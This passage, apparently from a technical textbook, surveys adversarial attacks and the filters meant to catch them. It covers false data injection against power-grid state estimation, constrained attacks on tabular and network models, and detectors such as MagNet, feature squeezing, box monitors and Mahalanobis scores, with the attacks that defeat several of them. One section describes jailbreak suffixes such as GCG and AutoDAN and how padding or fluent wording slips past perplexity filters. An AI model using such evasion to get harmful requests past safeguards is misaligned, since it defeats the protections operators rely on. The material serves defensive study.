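In electricity grids, attackers can satisfy a linking rule exactly without any search. A control centre estimates the state of its grid from meter readings. In the simplified linear model that engineers often use,

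z = Hx + e.

The list z holds the m meter readings, x holds the n unknown quantities that describe the grid's state, and e holds the measurement errors. The grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines determine the matrix H. The control centre computes the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings, then checks the residual z − Hx̂, which is the difference between the readings and the values x̂ implies. If the size of the residual, ‖z − Hx̂‖, exceeds a threshold, the centre concludes that some readings are bad.

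Suppose three equally accurate meters measure the same quantity and each reads 10. The best estimate is their average.

| Readings | Estimate | Residuals | Size of residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 13, 10, 10 | 11 | 2, −1, −1 | 2.4 |
| 13, 13, 10 | 12 | 1, 1, −2 | 2.4 |
| 13, 13, 13 | 13 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Suppose three meters measure the same quantity. If an attacker adds 3 to one reading, it leaves a residual. Adding 3 to all three leaves none, even though the estimate is now wrong by 3. If the attacker adds 3 to only two, the unaltered meter has the largest residual. Engineers have traditionally removed the reading with the largest residual, which here would leave two false readings that agree perfectly.

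Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, prove that this works for any grid in the linear model. The attacker chooses an error c for the estimate and adds Hc to the readings. The estimate shifts from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

The new residual equals the old one, so the false readings pass whenever the true ones would have, however large the attacker makes the error c. The residual test checks whether the readings agree with each other, and false readings can agree as well as true ones. The second premise can therefore be proved for this filter.

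The hard part for the attacker is altering enough meters. Liu and colleagues prove that any m − n + 1 meters are enough. In the example this is 3 − 1 + 1 = 3, or every meter. Large grids are often easier to attack because one state variable affects only a few meters. In simulations of a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, altering 10 was enough in most cases to add a chosen error to one variable.

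Those figures assume that the attacker can choose which meters to alter. An attacker who could alter only a random 30% of the meters had about a 60% chance of finding any undetected attack in the largest test grid and a 10% chance in a smaller one.

The attacker also has to know H, but Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) note in a longer article of the same title that H changes often because of maintenance and equipment failures, and that normally only guarded control centres hold the current version. Many meters stand in protected substations, and experienced operators may notice that something is wrong. The linear model also becomes inaccurate for large grids, which may limit the effect of an attack based on it.

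Protecting the meters and the grid's configuration therefore matters more here than the threshold does. A strict threshold still helps against an attacker who controls a single meter and exploits the tolerance for measurement noise. If the threshold in the example were 2.5, adding 3 to one meter would go unnoticed and shift the estimate by 1.

### Attacks that obey network rules

Sheatsley and colleagues (2020) tested whether rules of this kind protect machine-learning models. They attacked neural networks trained on two network traffic datasets and, for comparison, on handwritten digits and German traffic signs. On the network data, they tried to make malicious flows look benign.

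The researchers identified a flow's protocol as the feature that limits the others, then recorded which features occurred with each protocol in the training data. After coding categories as separate yes-or-no features, they found 112 features that could occur with TCP but only 27 with UDP. Their attack changes the most influential feature first and repairs conflicts along the way. If it changes the service of a UDP flow to FTP, a file-transfer service that requires TCP, it also switches the protocol to TCP and sets every feature that TCP does not allow to zero.

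More than 95% of the attacks succeeded, about the same rate as on the images. For one of the network models, the attack changed an average of about four features per flow. It often changed the service to IRC, an old chat system, and raised the number of files that the connection had accessed. Flows with these values were mostly benign in the training data. The model had learned this pattern, and the attack exploited it without breaking any protocol rule.

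The researchers didn't send the altered flows over a network. Changing the service to IRC is legal, but an attack on a web server may stop working if it is sent to a chat service. Sheatsley and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to confirm whether an altered attack still works, particularly with data collected on outdated networks.

Instead, they tested what happens when an attacker cannot alter most features. They made 17.7 million attempts using 317 typical malicious flows, and each attempt could change only a random selection of the 41 features. The success rate began to fall once the attacker controlled only about 12 features, and with five it was just under 50%. This shows that the models make errors even in small parts of the accepted region. But real attackers do not control a random selection, and the features they can change may be less useful than average.

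### Stronger attacks on tabular models

Tabular data are records, such as loan applications or flow records, with named features. Simonetto and colleagues tested five neural-network designs for such data on four tasks: recognising phishing addresses, loans that will not be repaid, botnet traffic, and intensive-care patients who will die. Their attack first tries a gradient method with penalties. If this fails, it runs a genetic search, which generates many altered inputs and keeps those that come closest to fooling the model with small changes and few broken rules. An altered input that broke any rule counted as a failed attack.

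The table shows the percentage of inputs from these four groups that each model labelled correctly before and after the attack.

| Model | Phishing | Loans | Botnet | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 93.6 → 8.9 | 69.5 → 7.9 | 95.3 → 95.3 | 75.5 → 45.9 |
| RLN | 94.4 → 10.8 | 68.3 → 0.0 | 97.8 → 94.0 | 77.5 → 60.9 |
| VIME | 92.5 → 49.5 | 67.0 → 2.4 | 95.1 → 40.8 | 72.3 → 50.3 |
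| STG | 93.3 → 58.0 | 66.4 → 53.6 | 95.3 → 95.3 | 77.6 → 63.8 |
| TabNet | 93.4 → 11.0 | 67.4 → 0.4 | 96.1 → 0.0 | 79.7 → 5.3 |

On the loan data, the attack lowered TabNet's accuracy from 67.4% to 0.4%, although it could not change the 19 features that the lender controls. Each feature was bounded by its smallest and largest values among about 915,000 training loans. By the formula in the previous section, such bounds would reject only about one legitimate application in 10,000. They also left the attack enough room to bring four of the five models below 8% accuracy.

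The botnet data have 360 rules, and the gradient method failed against all five models. But the genetic search reduced TabNet's accuracy to zero. When Simonetto and colleagues doubled the number of search rounds from 100 to 200, the accuracy of RLN and VIME fell below 40%, and with 1,000 rounds it fell to zero. TabTransformer and STG stayed robust throughout. Either no input within the allowed distance evades these two models, or the search did not find one.

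Rules can look like strong protection when they are tested only against a weak attack. On the phishing data, an earlier gradient attack with penalties lowered TabTransformer's accuracy only from 93.6% to 91.9%. The improved version lowered it to 10.9% with the same model and rules.

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) extended the tests to more than 200 models and added a collection of harmless and malicious Windows programs. Each program has 24,222 features, most of which appear in all seven rules. Even without hardening, all five designs recognised at least 93% of the malicious programs under attack. This is the clearest case in these tests of an attacker who knows the rules and still fails, but programs that evade the models may exist.

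Adversarial training can make the second premise less likely to hold by removing some of the model's errors inside the accepted region. It raised TabTransformer's accuracy on attacked loans from 7.9% to 70.3%. But it also ruined some models. On the loan data, TabNet no longer recognised any bad loans, even without an attack.

### Secret bounds, limited queries and substitute models

Keeping the bounds secret offers little protection when they are ranges taken from data. Suppose the filter's bounds come from 100,000 past inputs, and the attacker has collected 1,000 legitimate inputs of the same kind. The largest value of a feature is equally likely to come from any of the 101,000 inputs, so the chance that it comes from one of the attacker's is about 1%. An attacker who stays within the range of their own sample will therefore rarely exceed the filter's upper bound, and the same reasoning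 applies to the lower bound.

The attacker can also test the filter if they can see whether it accepted an input. They start from an accepted input and vary one feature at a time, and each attempt halves the range that could contain the bound. Seven attempts locate a bound to within 1% of the feature's scale, so finding both bounds of 20 features takes 280 attempts. Many of these attempts raise alarms, so an attentive operator has a good chance of noticing.

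Secret rules that link features are harder to guess, but a careful attack may satisfy them without knowing them. Ben-Tov and colleagues attacked a phishing detector whose filter used rules from Valiant's algorithm. With access to the rules, 87.6% of their altered inputs fooled the model and obeyed every rule, compared with at most 60% in the 2021 tests by Sheatsley and colleagues. Without access, the figure was 77.7%. A standard gradient attack without access reached only 3.3%, because it changes many features at once and disturbs the relations between them. Ben-Tov and colleagues' attack makes small changes to few features, so most of the original relations remain.

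Keeping the rules secret helps more when they are stricter. When Ben-Tov and colleagues used denial constraints instead, attackers who didn't know the constraints succeeded much less often. But the constraints also rejected 4.6% to 15.3% of legitimate test records, depending on the dataset.

Query limits hinder attackers who have to search on the live system. The genetic search in *TabularBench* generates 100 candidates in each of 100 rounds, or about 10,000 per input. A bank would notice someone submitting 10,000 loan applications. An attacker with a substitute model can run the search on that model and submit only the result.

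In 2020, Sheatsley and colleagues measured how well this works by splitting the training data into five parts and training a separate model on each. On the network data, an average of 73% of the inputs that fooled one neural network also fooled another. They then combined the most frequent changes into a fixed recipe that an attacker can apply to any flow. Inputs altered with this recipe transferred in 97% of cases, and changing only three features was sometimes enough to fool a model on more than 80% of flows.

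Their substitutes had the same design and used data from the same collection, which a real attacker may not have. Features hidden from the attacker are another obstacle. In a credit-scoring example from Simonetto and colleagues, the applicant fills in some features and the bank computes others internally. The applicant can't easily tell how a change to the form will affect the hidden features, or whether it will break a rule that links them.

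### Inputs that nobody can build

All these attacks produce lists of numbers, but an attacker needs a real web page, program or connection with those numbers. Rules taken from data exclude some impossible lists but not all. For example, an attack on a phishing detector may produce numbers describing an impossible page, on which every link is empty but 20% of the links lead to other websites.

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this step on 11 phishing pages that criminals had recently put online. They ran the attack on each page's features, then used the result as a guide for editing the page's code and address by hand. With the best version of the attack, they built pages that evaded the detector for six of the 11. The edited pages looked the same as the originals. For the other five, they either could not build the page or the detector still caught it.

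The denial constraints did not increase the number of pages they could build, because the constraints did not capture subtle relations such as those between different shares of links. Altering only a few features helped more. It also took less work, since editing a few link addresses is easier than changing several parts of a page that depend on each other. A large change to the web address might have required buying a new domain.

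Eleven pages are too few to estimate the success rate reliably, and the detector used only ten features. But even if half of the recipes fail, a phisher can discard those pages and put the others online.

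## Scoring how unusual an input is

A range check accepts a flow that is unusually long, large and fast, as long as no single value crosses its bound. An anomaly score adds the deviations up. If feature i has mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ (roughly, the typical distance of its values from the mean), a simple score is

s(x) = ((x₁ − μ₁)/σ₁)² + … + ((xₙ − μₙ)/σₙ)².

The table compares this score, with a threshold of 11.3, to a range check that allows values within three standard deviations of the mean. With three independent, normally distributed features, each filter flags about 1% of legitimate inputs.

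| Deviations of the three features | Range check | Score | Filter using the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | accepts | 18.8 | rejects |
| 3.1, 0, 0 | rejects | 9.6 | accepts |

The filter accepts inputs inside a ball instead of a box when features are measured in standard deviations. This makes little difference to an attacker who knows the filter. If an altered input scores too high, the attacker can move all its features towards their means until the score falls to the threshold, much as clipping moves an input back into a box.

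### Invalid, rare, unfamiliar and harmful

"Unusual" can mean several things. The examples below are flows in an office network whose filter learned from two years of records, and each flow is unusual in only one of four senses.

| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | It breaks a rule that valid inputs obey | A logging fault gives one harmless flow in twenty a duration of −1 second, and did so in the training data too |
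| Rare | Few inputs are like it | The yearly backup, which appears twice in the training data |
| Outside the training distribution | The training data do not cover its source or situation | Video calls from new software, now a fifth of all traffic |
| Harmful | Acting on it does damage | Spam from infected office computers, which is common now and was common in the training data |

The rules described so far detect invalid inputs. Anomaly scores measure how rare an input is and how far it is from the training data, so they tend to flag the backup and the video calls and to pass the spam. They may also pass the flows with negative durations, because these are common. Neither the rules nor the scores measure harm, so an anomaly score stops attackers only if their inputs are also unusual.

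### Why low density is a poor test

Many anomaly scores use an estimate of probability density. The density at a point is the probability that an input falls in a tiny region around it, divided by the region's volume. Rejecting inputs with low density works badly when there are many features.

In a standard normal distribution, every feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density at distance r from the centre is proportional to exp(−r²/2), so it is highest at the centre. With 10,000 features, r² is the sum of 10,000 squares that average 1 each, so it averages 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 141. Almost all samples therefore lie between 98 and 102 from the centre. Samples almost never fall near the centre, even though the density there is e⁵⁰⁰⁰ times higher than at distance 100.

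Samples rarely fall near the centre because there is so little volume there. Moving from 50 to 100 units from the centre divides the density by about 10^1,629, but it multiplies the volume of a thin shell by about 10^3,010. Coin tosses show the same effect. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 10,000 tosses is all heads, but a typical sequence has about 6,000 heads.

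A filter that rejects only low-density inputs would accept an input at the centre more readily than any real sample. The score at the start of this section has the same flaw, since an input whose features all equal their means scores 0. With photographs, such an input is a blurred average of all the pictures and looks like none of them.

### Foreign images that score as more likely

The same problem appears in generative models, which learn the distribution of their training data and can produce new examples. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a dataset of animal and vehicle photographs, then used it to score photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. Glow computes an image's density exactly. The researchers expressed this density in bits per pixel value, where fewer bits mean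 a higher density.

| Training data | Images scored | Bits per value |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New CIFAR-10 images | 3.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 2.39 |
| CIFAR-10 | Images of a single colour | 0.59 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | New clothes | 2.96 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | Handwritten digits | 1.83 |

The model assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers than to the animals and vehicles. The gap was about 1.1 bits for each of an image's 3,072 values, so a typical house number has a density about 2^3,300 times as high. Two other types of generative model gave the same ranking, and averaging five Glow models did not change it. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images.

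Nalisnick and colleagues explain this by variance, the square of the standard deviation. The two datasets have similar average pixel values, but the house numbers vary less around them, so they lie closer to the centre of the CIFAR-10 distribution. For a simplified version of Glow, an approximate calculation predicts the observed ranking whatever the model's weights. In a direct test, reducing the contrast of images raised their likelihood, as the explanation predicts. An attacker could presumably reduce an image's contrast to get it past a density filter, but the filter fails on house numbers even without an attacker.

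A year later, the same group proposed checking whether an input's likelihood is typical of normal data (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*). An input can fail under this test because its likelihood is too high or too low. In the example with 10,000 features, such a test might accept only points at a distance of 98 to 102 from the centre, which excludes the centre itself. The test detected the foreign images in several of the hard cases from the first paper.

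An input with a typical likelihood can still be unusual in other ways. For example, the point (100, 0, 0, …, 0) is at distance 100 from the mean and passes the test, even though its first feature is 100 standard deviations from the mean. An attacker who can compute the likelihood can also adjust an input until its likelihood falls in the accepted range.

### Reconstruction error and MagNet

Reconstruction error avoids densities altogether. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to copy its input to its output, usually through a hidden layer too small to store everything. After training on normal data, it should copy normal inputs well and others badly. The anomaly score is the difference between the input and the copy:

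E(x) = ‖x − ae(x)‖.

The survey *Security Matters* (2018) notes that a low reconstruction error does not mean that an input is close to legitimate data. Suppose normal inputs are pairs of nearly equal numbers between 0 and 10. An autoencoder could store only their average and return it twice. It would copy (4, 4) perfectly but turn (4, 6) into (5, 5), an error of about 1.4. It would also copy (40, 40) perfectly, although no normal input contains a 40.

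Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, built a defence for image classifiers on this idea. It works in four steps:

1. One or more autoencoders learn from normal images only.
2. MagNet measures the reconstruction error of each new image and rejects the image if the error exceeds a threshold. The threshold comes from normal images set aside for the purpose, at a chosen false-alarm rate.
3. For colour photographs, MagNet also runs the classifier on the image and on its copy, and rejects the image if the two sets of label probabilities differ too much.
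4. If the image passes, the classifier labels the autoencoder's copy instead of the original.

MagNet's last step repairs inputs whose changes are too small for the detectors to catch. On handwritten digits, each detector flagged at most 0.1% of the normal images used to set its threshold. MagNet rejected or correctly labelled more than 99% of adversarial digits from nine of ten attacks and 92% from the tenth. On CIFAR-10, this share ranged from 76% to 100% across attacks, and accuracy on normal images fell from 90.6% to 86.8%.

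These attackers knew the classifier but not MagNet. In a separate test, Meng and Chen removed the detectors and attacked the classifier together with the autoencoder that repairs images, and accuracy on the adversarial CIFAR-10 images fell to about zero. They then trained eight autoencoders and picked one at random for each test. The attacker prepared images against only one of the eight, and accuracy rose to about 81%.

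That figure comes almost entirely from the random choice of autoencoder. The attack succeeded whenever MagNet picked the autoencoder the attacker had used, which was one time in eight, and otherwise accuracy was about 93%. Seven eighths of 93% is 81%. The test does not show how well the defence works against an attacker who prepares images to fool all eight autoencoders at once.

In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017), Carlini and Wagner, who had evaded ten other detectors earlier that year, defeated MagNet with changes only slightly larger than those needed to fool an undefended classifier. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) reports that MagNet is less effective against an attack called EAD, which limits the sum of all pixel changes, even if the attacker doesn't know about the defence.

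Meng and Chen's definition of an adversarial input also excludes inputs that occur naturally, so it leaves out the classifier's ordinary mistakes, which an attacker can use too. Their reason is that searching large collections for natural mistakes is laborious.

Researchers still use reconstruction error. In *FeatureLens*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) list an autoencoder-based detector among attempts to handle a wider range of attacks. They say that unstable performance across different data remains a problem for detectors that examine only the input.

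### Feature squeezing

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) simplifies the image with fixed operations instead of an autoencoder, then compares the classifier's outputs before and after. Losing a little detail should not change a legitimate image's label, but it may stop an attack that depends on tiny changes.

One operation reduces the number of values a pixel can take. If only black (0) and white (1) are allowed, a pixel of 0.1 becomes 0, and it still becomes 0 if an attacker raises it to 0.4. This removes small changes to many pixels. A second, the median filter, replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, which removes large changes to a few pixels. A third averages similar patches from different parts of the image.

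The filter runs the classifier on the original and on each simplified copy. It then adds up the differences between the label probabilities:

s(x) = ‖g(x) − g(x_simplified)‖₁.

Here g(x) is the classifier's list of probabilities for x. Suppose the classifier gives an altered picture 90% for "gibbon" and 10% for "panda", but gives its simplified copy 20% and 80%. Each probability changes by 0.7, so the score is 1.4 out of a possible 2. If a legitimate picture changes only from 95% and 5% to 90% and 10%, its score is 0.1. The filter uses the highest score among the simplified copies and rejects the image if that score exceeds the threshold.

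Xu and colleagues tested the filter with up to eleven attacks per dataset. The attackers did not know about it.

| Images | Threshold | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.0029 | 4.0% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.14 | 4.9% | 84.5% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 1.21 | 8.3% | 85.9% |

The threshold can be very low for the digits because they are almost black and white already, so simplifying them barely changes the classifier's output. Simplifying colour photographs changes the output more, even for legitimate images, so the threshold has to be much higher.

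The filter did much worse than its average on one of the oldest and fastest attacks, the single gradient step that made a model label a panda as a gibbon. On CIFAR-10, it caught only 21% of the images made this way. Xu and colleagues suspect that the changes were too large for their operations to remove. The filter also flagged 20% to 25% of failed attacks, which could alert an operator before the attacker succeeds.

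The researchers compared their filter, feature squeezing, with MagNet's detectors at equal false-alarm rates. On digits, at 0.4% false alarms, MagNet caught 96% of successful attacks and feature squeezing caught 79%. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, at 1.3% false alarms, MagNet caught 50% and feature squeezing caught 62%. Both filters missed a large share of the attacks on photographs even though the attacker knew nothing about the filters. The comparison leaves out MagNet's repair step, which would have corrected some of the attacks its detectors missed.

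### Attacks designed for feature squeezing

An attacker who knows the filter needs an image that the classifier gets wrong in the same way before and after simplification. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, searched for such images by running two copies of the classifier, one on the image and one on its smoothed version, and following the gradients of both. Rounding pixel values gives no useful gradient, because a tiny change usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so they left rounding out of the gradient and checked during the search whether the rounded image also passed. If a search failed, they could restart it from a slightly different image.

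The attacks succeeded on every image tried, for both digits and CIFAR-10. The filter used two of the three operations and a threshold of about 0.31. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial images scored 0.17 on average, while the original photographs scored 0.23. No threshold could have stopped most of the attacks without also rejecting many ordinary photographs.

The attack required larger changes. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from the original rose from 0.21 to 0.60, which the researchers still consider very small. On digits, it rose from 1.38 to 4.76.

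Xu and colleagues reran the attack on digits with their own classifier and the much stricter threshold of 0.0029. It succeeded for 68% of images when the attacker accepted any wrong label, and for 24% when the attacker targeted the label with the lowest predicted probability. Many of the altered digits looked suspicious or unrecognisable. When the researchers limited the change per pixel to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, a common limit for digits, at most 1% of attacks succeeded.

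Choosing the cutoff between black and white at random lowered the attack's success rate from 68% to 17%, with no limit on the size of the change. An attacker who prepared for three possible cutoffs at once raised the rate to 47%, though with even larger changes.

The two groups disagree partly about what counts as a successful attack. The size limit makes sense if a person will look at the image, but many systems process images that nobody sees. Xu and colleagues also defend their filter using only images of digits, for which the threshold can be extremely low. On CIFAR-10 their threshold is 1.14, far above the scores of the adversarial images that He and colleagues produced. But He and colleagues did not require those images to get past the third operation, so some might fail the full filter.

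*Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) showed that known attacks could get past the filter at stronger settings. It recommends testing every defence against the strongest attack whose images still look similar to the originals.

Later detectors use the same idea with different measurements. *Feature-Filter* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) removes fine detail that people barely notice, much as JPEG compression does, and rejects the image if its label changes. This method needs no threshold, but an attacker can still look for an image that the classifier gives the same wrong label before and after the detail is removed.

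Yang and colleagues instead compute 51 features of the image, such as the share of fine detail and the directions in which brightness changes, and train a small classifier to detect attacks from these features. Its accuracy was 97.8% to 99.75% on the kinds of attack it had trained on, and 86.2% to 99.6% on others. These attacks target the image classifier, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method would work against an attacker who also targets the 51 features. Accuracy also combines missed attacks with false alarms, so if half the test images were legitimate, an accuracy of 97.8% could mean false alarms on up to 4.4% of the legitimate images.

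### Perplexity filters for text

Text has no pixel values to smooth, but a language model can measure how predictable it is. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is

(p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(−1/n).

Four tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 have a perplexity of 4, as if the model had chosen each one from four equally likely tokens. A perplexity filter rejects text whose perplexity is above a threshold. The base-2 logarithm of perplexity is the average number of bits per token, so this is the same kind of score that gave misleading results for the house numbers. It also has the same weakness, which is that it can miss unusual text that is easy to predict. A phrase repeated a hundred times gets a low perplexity, although hardly anyone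 writes like that.

These filters became popular in 2023 as a defense against GCG, an attack program that adds a string of tokens to a forbidden request to make a language model comply. The strings usually look like gibberish. *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) measured the perplexity of such requests with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and found it extremely high. But many kinds of harmless prompts also scored high, so false alarms were a serious problem. A classifier that used both perplexity and prompt length largely solved this problem on the paper's test data.

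A long prompt can hide a short stretch of gibberish because perplexity is an average over all the tokens. Suppose a prompt contains 180 ordinary tokens with a probability of 1/10 each, followed by 20 gibberish tokens with a probability of 1/10,000 each. The gibberish alone has a perplexity of 10,000, but the whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 20, compared with 10 for the ordinary part. A filter can avoid this dilution by scoring short stretches of text separately, but it then makes more comparisons per prompt, and a single odd name or line of code is more likely to cause a false alarm.

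An attacker who knows the filter can search for a string that is both effective and easy to predict. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, found such strings hard to produce with the search programs of the time. Text changes in whole tokens, so an attacker can't take the tiny gradient steps that work on images. But later that year, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues presented *AutoDAN*, which builds its string one token at a time and weighs readability against effect at each step. Its readable strings passed perplexity filters and still got language models to comply.

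An attacker can also skip the search and write a persuasive request in ordinary sentences, or have another language model write it. Such a request has low perplexity because it is fluent, and newer language models make fluent text easier to produce. In 2026, a perplexity filter is still useful against machine-made gibberish but offers almost no protection against a well-written harmful request.

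## Finding anomalies in a model's hidden layers

The filters described so far examine the input or the model's final output. A filter can also test the numbers the model computes in between, where a change as faint as the one to the panda picture may have grown large.

### Why a small change may grow, and why it may not show

*Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* (Wójcik, Morawiecki et al., 2020) explains the growth by how much each layer can increase the distance between two inputs. If each layer can multiply that distance by up to 1.5, ten layers can turn a distance of 1 into 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A change grows this much only if every layer stretches it as far as it can. Random noise rarely grows this much, but gradient-based attacks search for changes that have a large effect on the output.

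A change that grows through the layers can still go undetected, because the same layers also pull ordinary pictures apart. An altered picture stands out only if it lies further from the training data than ordinary pictures do. A layer can also erase a change. In the ReLU example in the first section, a sum of −5 became 0, and it would still become 0 if an attack raised it to −1.

Near the end of the network, the altered picture's hidden values have to resemble those typical of the wrong label in at least some respects. In a classifier with ten labels and 200 values in its last hidden layer, each label's score is a weighted sum of those values. To score exactly like an ordinary picture of a gibbon, the altered picture has to satisfy only ten equations, which leaves at least 190 dimensions free. An attack that ignores the filter may leave unusual values in those dimensions, which the filter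 can detect, but an attack that takes the filter into account can use the same freedom to make the values look ordinary.

Wójcik and colleagues looked for the layers of image classifiers where altered pictures stand out. They trained autoencoders on the representations of normal pictures at several layers, then measured how badly the autoencoders reconstructed the representations of altered pictures. Pictures altered with a single gradient step already stood out in early layers. Pictures altered by three stronger attacks stayed close to normal data for several layers and stood out mainly in the last ones. These attacks were PGD, an attack by Carlini and Wagner, and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label.

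By contrast, Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples*, warn that a filter should not rely on the last layer alone, because altered pictures can become indistinguishable in that layer from ordinary pictures of whatever the model mistakes them for. The findings probably disagree because the attacks differ. DeepFool stops close to the boundary between two labels, where few ordinary pictures lie, whereas Sotgiu and colleagues use an attack that pushes the picture as far as possible towards the wrong label.

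### Box monitors

The hidden-layer counterpart of a range check is a box monitor, which Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, built for image classifiers. They construct it separately for each label:

1. Run the trained network on the training images with that label and record the values in one hidden layer. Leave out images that the network gets wrong.
2. Sort the recorded lists into clusters of similar lists.
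3. For each cluster, store the smallest and largest value of every hidden unit. These bounds form a box.

The network then labels a new image as usual, and the monitor checks whether the image's hidden values lie inside one of the boxes for that label. If they don't, the system outputs "do not know".

In a small example from the paper, a layer has two units. The training images with label A give the lists (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48), so the box for A runs from 0.30 to 0.52 in the first unit and from 0.45 to 0.51 in the second. The box for label B runs from 0 to 0.04 in the first unit and from 0.27 to 0.39 in the second. The table applies these boxes to three invented images, all of which the network labels A.

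| Hidden values | Monitor | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| (0.45, 0.50) | accepts | inside the box for A |
| (0.20, 0.42) | rejects | outside both boxes |
| (0.02, 0.30) | rejects | inside the box for B, but labelled A |

A single range check for all labels would accept all three images. The last row is most relevant to adversarial inputs because it describes an image whose hidden values still resemble those of its original label. The clusters also make the monitor stricter, because if the images of one label form two separate groups, a single box around both would include the empty space between them.

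The monitor never rejects an image used to build its boxes. For new images, the formula for ranges taken from data gives a rough false-alarm rate. About 1.3% of legitimate images fall outside a single box with 40 hidden values and 6,000 training images per label, and about 15% do with 84 hidden values and 1,000 images per label. These sizes roughly match the last hidden layers and the datasets that Henzinger and colleagues used. The true rate may be higher, because the network has fitted its training images more closely than new ones, or lower, because many hidden values are exactly 0. For German traffic signs, where most labels had few training images, the researchers enlarged every box by 10%. On handwritten digits with five known labels, enlarging the boxes by about 9% removed all false alarms in the test.

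Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on unfamiliar images, not attacks. They trained networks on some of the labels in four datasets, then added images with the remaining labels. A filter that rejected low-confidence answers did poorly when the network had been trained on only a few labels, because the network often classified unknown objects with nearly 100% confidence. The box monitor caught many of these images. Monitoring four layers of the digit network took about two seconds for 10,000 images on a laptop.

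The researchers also tried octagons, which add limits on the sum and difference of every pair of hidden values. These limits resemble the rules that link features in flow records. Checking octagons in one layer took 121 seconds. Boxes in four layers detected more unfamiliar digits with fewer false alarms, though the comparison favours boxes because they covered more layers. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) also considered more flexible shapes with slanted sides but kept boxes, partly because a monitor can build, store and check them efficiently.

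### Hidden values that rise and fall together

Range checks miss unusual combinations of ordinary values. Suppose two hidden values a and b each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. A range check that allows values from −3 to 3 accepts both (2, 2) and (2, −2). The simple anomaly score, which adds the squared deviations, is 8 for both points. Neither method distinguishes the two points, although only (2, −2) breaks the usual pattern.

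The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account. For two values with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, its square is

d² = (a² − 2ρab + b²)/(1 − ρ²).

| Hidden values | Range check at 3 | Calculation of d² | Distance d |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | accepts | (4 − 7.2 + 4)/0.19 = 4.2 | 2.1 |
| (2, −2) | accepts | (4 + 7.2 + 4)/0.19 = 80 | 8.9 |

The gap arises because the two values nearly always move together, so their difference, a − b, has a standard deviation of only 0.45. At (2, −2), the difference is 4, which is 8.9 standard deviations from its mean. If the values are normally distributed, about 12% of legitimate inputs lie further out than (2, 2), and practically none lie further out than (2, −2).

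For a longer list of hidden values z with mean μ, the formula becomes

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

The covariance matrix Σ records how much each value varies and how each pair varies together. Multiplying by its inverse Σ⁻¹ gives the most weight to deviations in directions where normal data hardly vary.

### The Mahalanobis score

Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, turned this distance into one of the best-known hidden-layer detectors. They first compute the mean representation of each label at each layer, and one covariance matrix per layer that all labels share. The detector then treats a new input x as follows:

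1. At each layer, it finds the label whose mean is nearest in Mahalanobis distance.
2. It changes x by a tiny gradient step that brings the representation closer to that mean.
3. It runs the changed input through the network and measures the distance to the nearest mean again.
4. It multiplies each layer's result by a weight and adds up the products.

If f(x) is the representation at one layer and μ_c the mean for label c, the distance at that layer is

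M(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

The second step applies the attacker's method in reverse, altering the input to make it look more normal. This is meant to better separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

The method assumes that each label's representations follow a normal distribution. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes how Lee and colleagues checked this. They replaced the network's softmax step with a rule that picks the label with the nearest mean, and the classifier worked about as well as before or better. This gives the assumption some support, but the rule can pick the right label even if a normal distribution fits poorly at the outer edge, where a detector's threshold lies.

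A covariance matrix is also hard to estimate. For a layer with 512 values, it contains 131,328 different numbers, and an estimate from 512 or fewer images has no inverse. Sharing one matrix between labels makes better use of the data, but it assumes that the representations vary in the same way for every label.

The layer weights come from logistic regression, which learns to separate normal inputs from those the detector should reject, using examples of both. Estimating the means and the covariance matrix requires only normal data. If the examples to reject all come from one attack, the weights may work better against that attack than against others.

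### Kernel density

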